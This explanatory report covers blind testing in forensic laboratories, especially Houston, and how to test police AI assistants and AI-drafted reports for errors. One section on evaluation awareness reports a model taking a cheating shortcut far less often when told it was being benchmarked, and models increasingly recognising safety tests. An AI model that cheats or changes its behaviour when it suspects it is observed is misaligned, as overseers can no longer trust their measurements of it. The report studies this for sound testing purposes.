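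Some of the earliest evidence came from laboratories that test urine for drugs. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control reported a study in which methadone clinics sent laboratories samples with known contents, disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories did worse on these than on samples they knew to be tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. Instruments have improved since then, so the old error rates are out of date, but better instruments do not stop people from taking extra care with samples they know are tests.

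### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center is one of the few forensic laboratories that have published results from blind tests. It examines evidence for the city's police but is independent of them. Following the recommendation in the 2009 national review, it began blind testing with blood samples in September 2015 and added drugs, firearms, DNA, fingerprints and digital evidence over the next three years.

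A quality team runs the programme, separate from the laboratory's sections and reporting to senior management. Before starting tests in a section, the team studied what police normally sent there, including the packaging, the types of offence and the wording of requests. For each test, it invents a suspect using a website that generates false names, picks a street address in Houston from an online map, and gets a case number from the police department's records system.

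The team prepares different evidence for each section of the laboratory. For drink-driving cases, it buys blood with a certified alcohol level and removes the supplier's label. For drug cases, it mostly uses drugs that police were about to destroy. Staff volunteers leave their fingerprints on objects such as crowbars and drink cans. For firearms cases, staff fire guns that police plan to destroy, their own guns, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection. When a case involves more than one gun, staff mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022, *Blind testing in firearms*). The examiner cannot see the marks under normal light, but the team can use them afterwards to tell which gun fired each item.

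The team then takes the evidence to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other item. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The team tells the officer about each test so that the officer will recognize the case if an analyst calls with a question.

By 2018 the team was aiming for hidden tests to equal 5 percent of the average number of cases each section had completed per month in the previous year. That came to 30 drug cases, 14 toxicology cases and one firearms case a month. The programme is still running. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the monthly goals in late 2025 included 13 toxicology cases, six drug cases and one firearms case.

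Mock evidence could do harm if it entered a database that police search for suspects. The laboratory therefore registers its fingerprint volunteers under aliases in the local database only. It presents their prints as evidence of burglaries, car thefts and other nonviolent crimes because, under its rules, prints from those crimes go no further than the local database. For DNA, analysts compare each unknown profile with an internal list of staff and purchased samples before they enter anything in CODIS, the national DNA database. In firearms cases, the team packages cartridge cases the way police do after entering them in the national ballistics database, but doesn't enter them.

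These safeguards have failed at least once. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the laboratory reported itself for accidentally uploading two test profiles to CODIS. The commission accepted the laboratory's corrective actions and took no further action.

### How analysts recognised the tests

The team submitted 973 tests between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms cases, and the examiners who gave them knew about the exercise. Analysts recognised about 6 percent of the other 861.

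| Section | Tests completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. Two analysts who sat near each other received parts of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun before.

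The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test. It charges them a dollar for reporting a real case as a test, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). The quality team uses the reports to make later tests more convincing. But Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts more alert to possible tests than they would be in ordinary work. Analysts may also have suspected some tests without reporting them, so 6 percent is a minimum for the share they noticed.

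### What the hidden tests found

The laboratory rated all 901 completed tests satisfactory, including some that missed the true answer. For example, a fingerprint case counted as satisfactory if the database search failed to list the person who had left the print. The source then went unidentified, even though nobody had made a mistake in comparing prints.

The blood alcohol results are the easiest to interpret. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundl and colleagues, 2019) covers 317 cases. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 samples that contained none. For the other 228, the average result at each alcohol level was between 0.4 and 6.3 percent below the target, within the laboratory's stated margin of about 9 percent. The lowest target was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for American drivers. Every result for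 that target was slightly low, between 0.073 and 0.078, so the measured error at the limit favoured the driver.

The fingerprint tests exposed a larger problem. Over two years the team put 376 prints into 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41 percent of the prints, even though the person who left each one was in the database. CSAFE reports that the search program had shown the examiner the right person in only two of these roughly 150 misses. The program listed the true source among its top ten candidates 41.7 percent of the time, below the 53.4 percent estimated from the quality of the prints. Examiners missed the source for 28 percent of the good prints and 52 percent of the worst ones.

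A standard declared test would not have caught this, because the supplier gives examiners both the crime-scene prints and the known prints to compare them with, whereas the blind test included the search. An AI assistant that searches a case file for passages before it answers can fail in the same way, and a tester who pastes the right passage into the question will miss that failure.

Two other faults were in the laboratory's procedures. A police officer had ticked a box to ask for fingerprint work on a drug package, but the supervisor and the analyst both missed the tick. The laboratory now has a third person check for it. In another case, an analyst copied text messages from a phone by hand and captured only some of them, so the laboratory rewrote its instructions.

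The tests also caught mistakes by the testers. An analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

### Inconclusive answers in firearms cases

Neuman and colleagues report on 51 firearms cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made 570 determinations in these cases, most of them about whether the same gun had fired two items. Nobody could establish the true answer for 12 of these, because the team had not marked the bullets or the marks had rubbed off. Another 29 concerned fragments and other items that examiners correctly judged unfit for comparison. The remaining 529 comparisons had a definite answer.

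| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The published figure for inconclusive answers is 40.3 percent, which includes the 29 unfit items in the total. Without them it is 42.5 percent.

No examiner matched items from different guns or ruled out the true gun. But when the items came from different guns, examiners ruled out a match in only about a quarter of comparisons. Neuman and colleagues explain that ruling out a gun requires more evidence than matching one, since ammunition, wear or damage can make two bullets from the same gun look different. Bullets were harder to compare than cartridge cases because a gun touches a cartridge case in more places. Examiners found 62 percent of bullet comparisons inconclusive, compared with 22 percent for cartridge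 cases.

The laboratory also made many cases hard on purpose to find the examiners' limits. For example, staff used Glock pistols, which leave poor marks on bullets, in four cases. Each item could also appear in several comparisons, so one badly damaged bullet could produce several inconclusive answers. For both reasons, 40 percent is not an estimate of how often Houston's examiners are undecided in real cases.

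Declared tests, in which examiners know they are being tested, had already shown that examiners are reluctant to rule out a gun. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, 228 examiners gave inconclusive answers more often when the guns were different. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) reports that almost half the answers in one declared firearms test were inconclusive. Houston found the same reluctance in examiners who mostly believed the case was real.

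Undark reports that in 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, and colleagues from the Houston laboratory reanalysed the inconclusive answers. They found that three of the 11 examiners had recognised test cases, although Neuman and colleagues had described the examiners as "truly blind". Examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a test case. Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist who has worked with Scurich, argued that the finding undermines all existing black-box studies.

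That claim is stronger than this evidence supports. The numbers are small, and all the examiners work in one laboratory. Examiners recognised some tests because the evidence was odd, and odd evidence may be harder to compare even when nobody suspects a test. Two researchers who had worked on firearms studies told Undark that the data or the comparison was unsound, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director and a co-author, thinks examiners do behave differently when they recognise a test but warns that the result may not apply to other examiners in the country.

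### What the Houston results leave open

The programme's results so far are too limited to give courts the error rates they have lacked, though *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, argues that Houston is on track to provide them. In the firearms tests, for example, examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons of different guns. If the true rate were 1 percent and every comparison were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no errors.

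The results also reflect the work of a second examiner, who checks every firearms comparison before the laboratory reports it and can usually see the first examiner's conclusion. Neuman and colleagues found only one documented disagreement between the two examiners in the blind cases from 2018 onwards. In a separate exercise, where the second examiner could not see the first conclusion, disagreements led to discussion in eight of 40 cases. The two sets of cases were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that second examiners agree more readily when they know the first conclusion.

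The laboratory also marks its own tests. Firearms managers prepare the evidence, predict the result and later decide whether an inconclusive answer was acceptable. In the early years they did not always record beforehand which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive. An outside body could hold the answer key and mark the tests, while the laboratory's staff disguised them as ordinary work.

Cost is one reason laboratories hesitate. Houston spent $28,901 on supplies for toxicology tests in 2018, but almost nothing on those for other sections. Staff time matters more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. It also needs police who will share their records system, lend their names and hand over unwanted guns and drugs. A laboratory on poor terms with its police force would find it hard to create a convincing test case.

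### Hiding the test from the model

A blind test of an AI assistant has to be hidden from both the detective using the assistant and the model behind it. A detective who recognises a test might open every cited page, and the model might also answer differently if it recognises one. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness".

The clearest recent example is a small experiment described in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In it, peralice gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anyone who had run the task only with that opening would have underestimated the cheating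 rate almost fivefold. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the opening made little difference, lowering the rate from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, so peralice calls it very tentative.

The companies' own tests suggest that models are recognizing tests more often. Reviewers examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report how the model's choices changed, or by how much. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recognized when it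 was being evaluated, according to its system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

If a model recognised every test but answered exactly as it would in real work, its measured error rate would still be accurate. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and it is the property a police force needs to check.

These findings also concern misconduct more than accuracy. A model that cheats less when it expects a grade will not necessarily read a witness statement more carefully, though it might search longer or say "cannot tell" more often. Northmere can measure the effect on accuracy by asking the assistant the same 500 questions twice, in new sessions, and telling it only one of those times that the questions are part of a test. If it got 60 wrong without the notice and 40 wrong with it, the error rate would be 12 percent in the undeclared test and 8 percent in the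 declared one. If the results were the same, the notice might have made no difference, or the assistant might have recognised the test both times.

An invented case file could be as easy to spot as Houston's neat handwriting, for example if all its documents dated from the same afternoon. Besides hiding the documents among irrelevant pages, Northmere can spread out their dates. To check whether the invented files pass as real, it can mix 50 of them with 50 real ones on a secure system and ask a separate copy of the model and some detectives to tell them apart. If they are right about half the time, they are doing no better than guessing.

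### Tests built from real usage

A tester can reuse real work instead of inventing files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast the model's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

Northmere could do something similar before it accepts a new version of its assistant. It would draw a random sample of questions that detectives asked last month, restore each case file to its state when the question was asked, and put the questions to the new version outside the live system. No detective would see or act on the answers. The questions would look genuine because they come from real casework, although a model could still notice clues such as an old date.

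This method has its own drawbacks. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a reviewer has to read the file to find them. It also works best for the first question in a conversation, because later questions often respond to the old version's answers. And it leaves out the detective, who may catch an error or make it worse.

| Method | Detective unaware? | Model unaware? | Answer known in advance? |
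|---|---|---|---|
| Declared test on invented files | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| Real questions, run again | No detective takes part | Probably | No |
| Fictional case in the live system | Yes, if convincing | Yes, if convincing | Yes |

Even a realistic test covers only the situations in it. OpenAI warned in the same system card that the absence of observed failures ["does not establish reliability across settings"]. Northmere should therefore use more than one of these methods, with many reused questions to test the model and fewer fictional cases to test the whole procedure.

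### Putting a fictional case into a police system

Houston's tests end with a laboratory report, but a police investigation can end with officers at somebody's door. A fictional case in a live system therefore needs stricter controls than a mock blood sample. Northmere uses this procedure:

1. The chief constable, prosecutors and the force's lawyers approve the rules. The force tells its staff that fictional cases will appear from time to time, but not when.
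2. A small team outside the investigation units writes each case and its answer key, and enters both in a confidential register. The team never adds an invented fact to a real person's file.
3. The team checks every name, date of birth and vehicle against police records so that none belongs to a real person. Houston could use real street addresses because its analysts do not visit them. Northmere uses only addresses and phone numbers that the force controls.
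4. The team chooses desk work that can wait, such as taking over an old burglary and summarising the evidence. A cooperating officer appears as the previous investigator and answers any questions.
5. A marker that only the team can see stops the records system from sending the case to national databases, other agencies or the crime statistics. The team tries this on a dummy record first and checks every day that nothing has left the system.
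6. The team watches the case while it is open. It withdraws the case at once if a detective plans to visit somebody, contact the public or apply for a warrant, or if a real emergency needs the detective's time.
7. Afterwards the team tells the detective, saves the assistant's answers and a record of what the detective did with them, and removes the case from the live system. It also removes any notes or summaries that mention the case, and keeps one sealed copy in case a court asks how the force tested its assistant.

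The assistant might retrieve the fictional documents while answering a question about a real case. If a detective asked about a real man named Martin Hale, the assistant could report that he was a suspect in the invented garage fire. Northmere can prevent this by making the documents searchable only from within the fictional case. But if its assistant normally searches across all cases, that restriction changes the system being tested, and the force would need a separate copy of the records to test those searches.

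Houston's 5 percent target would take a lot of work to meet at Northmere. Five percent of Northmere's 20,000 questions a year is 1,000, so if detectives ask about ten questions per case, the team would need 100 fictional cases. Each case would take three working days to write, for a total of 300 days, which is more than one person can do in a year. Northmere starts with 50 cases and relies on reused questions for the rest.

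### Reporting how many tests were recognised

Northmere records separately whether the detective or the model recognised each test. Detectives can report a suspected test at any time, and when the team reveals that a case was a test, it asks them again whether they suspected it. For the model, the team looks for remarks about a test in the answer and, if the supplier makes it available, in the reasoning the model writes before answering. This will miss some tests that the model recognised, and OpenAI warns that models may not keep putting such thoughts into words that people can read.

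Suppose the 50 fictional cases produce 500 questions.

| Who recognised the test? | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as far as the team can tell | 410 | 49 | 12% |
| Detective only | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Model only | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 55 | 11% |

Detectives recognised 40 questions as tests (8 percent), the model recognised 60 (12 percent), and at least one of them recognised 90 (18 percent). The force publishes all three figures with the full table. Its main error rate is 12 percent, from tests that nobody seems to have recognised, but it also reports the 11 percent rate for all tests. Leaving out recognised tests could introduce a different bias, since short, simple files may be easier to recognise as tests and easier to answer.

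The force also counts false alarms. If detectives report 12 cases as tests and only four are, they are probably suspicious of anything unusual, and some of the four correct reports may have been lucky guesses. Frequent false alarms are also a problem because a detective who mistakes a real case for a test may not take it seriously.

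## Testing the investigator and the assistant together

In Northmere's hidden tests, the assistant's error rate was 12 percent, but prosecutors and courts rarely see an assistant's output before an officer has corrected some errors, missed others and perhaps added a few. The error rate of the finished work therefore matters most. AI-drafted police reports are the best place to study it, although most trials so far have measured how long the reports take or how good they seem.

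### From the draft to the finished report

Suppose 4 percent of an assistant's drafts contain a material error, and officers catch 60 percent of these errors before they sign. The share of finished reports that keep one is:

4% × (1 − 60%) = 1.6%

That is 160 in every 10,000 reports. Nobody can calculate this figure from the assistant's error rate alone, because the share of errors that officers catch depends on how noticeable the errors are, how much time officers have and how much they trust the software.

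| Assistant | Drafts with a material error | Errors officers catch | Finished reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| New version, which officers check less carefully | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Rival product, whose errors are harder to notice | 3% | 30% | 2.1% |

The new version of the assistant makes half as many errors, but the finished reports are no better. The rival assistant also beats the current version when tested alone, but does worse when investigators use it.

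People tend to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief interviewed in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), says people check a new tool closely and then grow comfortable with it. If he is right, a test in the first month of use will overstate how well officers will check the tool's output a year later.

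Officers can also put errors into a correct draft. If they did so in 0.5 percent of the 9,600 correct drafts, 48 more reports would contain a material error, for a total of 208 in 10,000.

### How a ranked list affects fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer suggestions for decades. A database search like the one in the Mayfield case lists the most similar print first. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether the order of the list affects the examiner's decision. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework, and varied where the matching print appeared.

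Examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. They spent more time on whichever print came first.

Examiners could therefore reach different decisions about the same two prints depending on where the search program had ranked one of them. Testing the program and the examiner separately would have missed this. Some examiners have suggested hiding the program's scores and shuffling the list. That keeps the ranking from influencing examiners, but it also removes the ranking's benefit, since a good program usually puts the true source near the top.

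A drafted report probably influences its reader more than a ranked list does, because it offers one account instead of 15 candidates. An officer reviewing the draft is in much the same position as Houston's second firearms examiners, who could usually see the first examiner's conclusion and hardly ever disagreed with it.

### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and the officer enters basic details such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. Draft One sends the transcript, these details and Axon's own instructions to a large language model, which writes a narrative. The officer then edits the narrative, fills in missing information and confirms that the report is accurate.

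A mistake can enter when the software transcribes the audio, when the model writes the narrative or when the officer edits it. The draft also leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud. In one American trial, trainers therefore taught officers to describe what they were doing and seeing while the camera was running. The product changes what officers do at the scene as well as how they write about it afterwards.

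Hundreds of American police departments use Draft One (Fradella and White, *AI is writing police reports*, 2026). Fradella and White point out that nearly all convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account of what happened. Canada's national police are testing Draft One on cases from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not on major crimes such as murder (rdnewsnow, *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports*, 2026).

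### Trials that measured time

Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82 percent. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the product with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One while the other 43 wrote reports as usual, and compared the time the two groups spent on 755 reports.

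They found no significant difference. The main estimate was very imprecise because a few reports took far longer than the rest. The plausible range ran from about 107 minutes faster per report to 48 minutes slower. Without the longest 5 percent of reports, the average was about 47 minutes, and officers using Draft One took about three minutes longer. The range then narrowed to between four minutes faster and ten minutes slower, which rules out a saving anywhere near 82 percent.

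Ian Adams, who led the trial, told Just Science that about half of the officers who had used Draft One nevertheless believed it saved them time. If officers can be wrong about that, a police force should not rely on their impression of how carefully they check drafts either.

Other trials have also been disappointing. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the savings. In a 2025 study of a different AI tool, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that officers took 18.5 minutes longer per incident when they used it.

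The Manchester trial recorded only how long reports took, so it provides no direct evidence about errors. Officers saved no time, and Adams and colleagues suggest this may be because many already used templates for common offences and much of the work consists of entering names, property and evidence into forms, which Draft One did not do for them. These reasons could explain the result even if officers did not check the drafts carefully. Anchorage's experience, however, points to a conflict between saving time and catching errors, because the quickest way to save time with an AI draft is to skip the review that is supposed to make it safe.

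### What supervisors notice

A supervisor normally reads a report before approving it, which offers a second chance to catch errors. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 reviewers. All were sergeants or above, and they had been responsible for approving reports for about 22 years on average. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. The reviewers did not know which 20, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

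The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete. Adams, in a summary quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the drop in accuracy ratings as moving a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. Yet the reviewers approved both kinds of report equally often, about 22 percent of the time.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. If there were no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.038), but the researchers compared six qualities, which gave them six chances to find such a gap by luck. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. Six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3 percent of the time, which matches the published figure for this pattern. However, ratings are less independent than coin tosses, because a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything.

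A low accuracy rating also does not show that a report contains an error. A reviewer can spot a contradiction within a report, but needs the recording or another independent account to tell whether a consistent report is true. The study is better evidence about whether supervisors approve reports. The AI-assisted reports seemed less accurate, but supervisors did not send more of them back.

Courts can have even less information. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police in November 2026 about disclosing the use of AI in their reports. A court commissioner had complained of too little information about AI's role in two cases, according to the Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). A court can learn from disclosure that software helped write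 a report, but not whether the officer caught the software's mistakes.

### Errors that are easy to miss

In the best-known error in an AI-drafted police report, a body camera in Heber City, Utah, picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television, and the draft said that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that this is the safest kind of error, because nobody would approve such a report. The article contrasts it with a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband instead of "toward" it. "Into" suggests that he was going for a gun, and could help justify a search or a shooting.

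Fradella and White describe an error of the more dangerous kind that came to light in Australia in October 2026. A draft generated by Draft One stated that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". The draft reversed her meaning on a point that could affect an arrest, a charge or a bail decision.

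An officer found this error while testing the software on a past case. This shows that Draft One can make such a mistake, but not how often it does or how often officers would notice. Someone testing a product is looking for mistakes and has a reason to go back to the footage, while an officer with three more reports to finish may not.

Reading a false account can change what people remember, so even an officer who attended the incident may not notice a false detail in a report of it. *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* describes an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of the same incident. Some participants' reports contained false details. They all then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident.

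The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers also tested two safeguards: asking people to look actively for errors and having them watch the body-camera footage. The paper calls the safeguards "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same research question, describes the protection as partial.

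Reading a summary leaves a weaker impression than attending a violent incident, so the effect on officers could be smaller. But any such effect would be a serious problem for human review, because an officer who has absorbed a false detail from the draft will find that the draft matches their memory, and may later repeat the detail in court in good faith.

Adams recommends that officers do some of the work before the software writes a draft, for example by writing an outline or dictating their own account. They would then edit every sentence of the draft. Their earlier work should give them something to compare the draft with, and he expects them to remember the case better than if they had only reviewed a finished text. Nobody has yet shown how many errors this approach would prevent.

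### Axon's answer

As part of its reply to critics, Axon says it turns down the model's "creativity dial" to keep it from inventing things, as its AI product manager told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2024). That may well reduce inventions, but it cannot rule them out, because a language model builds text by choosing likely words. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist interviewed in Just Science, gives the example of a model that chooses "blue" because it is 51 percent likely, when another word was correct.

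The company also relies on the officer, who has to review the draft, fill in the gaps and sign the report. The ACLU (2024) replied that officers will not always review carefully, and that how many errors will get through is an important question. The EFF found that Draft One keeps no record of which words the AI wrote, so researchers cannot answer that question from finished reports.

Axon lets police forces start with minor offences and move on to serious ones once officers have experience, according to Police Magazine. This limits the harm from early mistakes. But a catch rate measured on shoplifting reports may not hold for a violent assault with five people shouting. Officers who have seen many correct drafts may also read the next one less carefully.

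Axon has also run a double-blind study of report quality. It says Draft One's reports used better terminology and were more coherent than those written by officers alone, and were about as complete, neutral and objective. Adams and colleagues want independent researchers to verify this. Even if they do, a report that is coherent and neutral in tone can still be factually wrong, for example by stating that a woman reported threats she had denied.

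Axon's newer product, Form One, has met similar criticism. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that police in Lafayette complained of inaccuracies after seven months, and that Axon's spokesperson responded that the police had early access to the product. The finished product may be better than an early version, but it needs its own test, which should include the officers who use it.

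### A four-arm test

Suppose Northmere is considering an assistant that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio. It compares four ways of producing a report, known as the arms of the trial:

- **Officer alone.** The officer writes the report without AI.
- **Assistant alone.** Nobody edits the draft.
- **Officer with assistant.** The officer reviews and edits the draft in the usual way.
- **Officer with planted errors.** The officer does the same, but the testers have altered some of the drafts.

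Actors perform 50 scripted incidents, which Northmere films with body cameras. The scripts and footage together provide the answer key. Each of 100 randomly chosen officers watches 15 of the recordings instead of attending the incidents, and writes five reports in each of the three arms that involve officers. No officer gets the same incident twice, and every incident appears equally often in each arm. For the assistant-alone arm, the testers save the drafts from the officer-with-assistant arm before anyone edits them.

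In the last arm, only one of each officer's five drafts contains a planted error, because officers would soon learn to expect errors if every draft had one. Officers write these reports last so finding a planted error does not make them more suspicious in the other arms. Reviewers check each report against the answer key without knowing which arm it came from.

| Arm | What Northmere counts | Result |
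|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | Reports with a material error | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Assistant alone | Drafts with a material error | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Officer with assistant | Reports with a material error | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Officer with planted errors | Planted errors left in the report | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Of the ten faulty reports that officers wrote with the assistant, eight kept an error from the draft and two contained an error the officer had added. Officers therefore caught 12 of the assistant's 20 errors, or 60 percent.

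Northmere could not tell from the 2 percent alone whether the product was dangerous or safe, so it needed the officer-alone arm for comparison. Officers make material errors in 3 percent of reports they write without AI, so the assistant reduces the rate by a third. If they had made errors in only 1 percent, the assistant would have doubled it. Northmere should also compare the kinds of error. For example, officers working alone might mostly leave things out, while those with the assistant might more often reverse what a witness said.

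The force should measure this baseline before it introduces the assistant. After a year of editing drafts, officers may have become slower or less careful at writing reports themselves, which would make the assistant look better by comparison.

An officer watching a recording cannot question the witness, smell alcohol or describe the scene aloud for the camera, as an officer at the incident could. Northmere can check how much this matters by having some officers attend staged incidents at its training centre. It can also ask half of the officers in the assistant arm to write short notes before they see the draft, to test whether Adams's advice reduces errors.

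Many police forces can't run a test like this. Most American departments lack the staff to judge whether AI-written reports are reliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Adams and Quinn both recommend a limited trial with outside researchers before a force buys a product, and Quinn wants the force to decide beforehand what result would justify buying it. Manchester decided not to buy after its trial showed no time savings. Axon had quoted more than $500,000 for a package that included Draft One, which Adams put at 23 percent of the department's budget after payroll.

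### Planting errors

In the example, the assistant made only 20 material errors in 500 drafts, too few to show which kinds officers tend to miss. Testers can solve this problem by planting as many errors as they need. They can remove a "not", attribute one person's words to another, or delete the sentence in which a suspect gives an alibi.

Some products put deliberate mistakes into drafts to check that officers are reading them. Axon lists "intentionally included errors" among Draft One's features, and Police1's *Automated report writing* says that some systems add random, obscure information for officers to find. These mistakes may discourage officers from signing a draft unread. But an officer can find an odd sentence by skimming, so removing it does not show that the officer compared the rest of the draft with the footage.

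Subtler planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. When a tester changes one sentence, the rest of the draft still matches the original version. An attentive reader will notice if a woman reports threats in one sentence but is not afraid of the man in a later one. When a language model makes the mistake itself, it may write later sentences that fit the mistake, so the draft contains no contradiction. Officers who know that a draft may contain a planted error will also read more carefully than usual, at least until they find it.

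Northmere's officers caught 80 percent of the planted errors but only 60 percent of the natural ones. If the force had assumed the two rates were the same, it would have expected draft errors to survive in 0.8 percent of finished reports, half the true figure of 1.6 percent.

To make planted errors more realistic, the testers can reproduce the assistant's real mistakes in other drafts, adjusting the surrounding sentences to match. As with the invented case files, they can check whether a colleague can tell the planted errors from the natural ones. Northmere should still report the catch rates for planted and natural errors separately, and use the planted errors mainly to compare kinds of error or ways of reviewing.

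If the product inserts deliberate mistakes and Northmere's officers will have that feature in daily use, Northmere should leave it on in the assistant arm, because it affects how they read. The testers should plant their own errors only in reports about staged incidents, because an officer who missed one in a real case would be signing a false statement that the force had written on purpose.

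## Finding errors in real cases and field trials

Real cases contain difficulties that testers don't think to include in staged incidents and invented files. They also show who believed an error, how long it lasted and what harm it did. But real cases have no set of correct answers to check against. Most errors in casework are never discovered, and those that are tend to come from cases that somebody had a reason to reopen.

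### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Facial recognition software compares a picture, such as a still from a bank's camera, with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used it in a bank fraud case and linked the suspect to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent six months in jail, and Fargo's police chief later admitted errors in the investigation (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

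Lipps is suing the city and a detective, alleging that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The city has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A similar lawsuit in Kentucky has got further. Police in the city of Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion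 by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

Such cases can show how an error gets past the people who are supposed to catch it. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treated a face match only as a lead. If the complaint is right, the policy was sound but the detective did not follow it, and testing the software would not have shown that.

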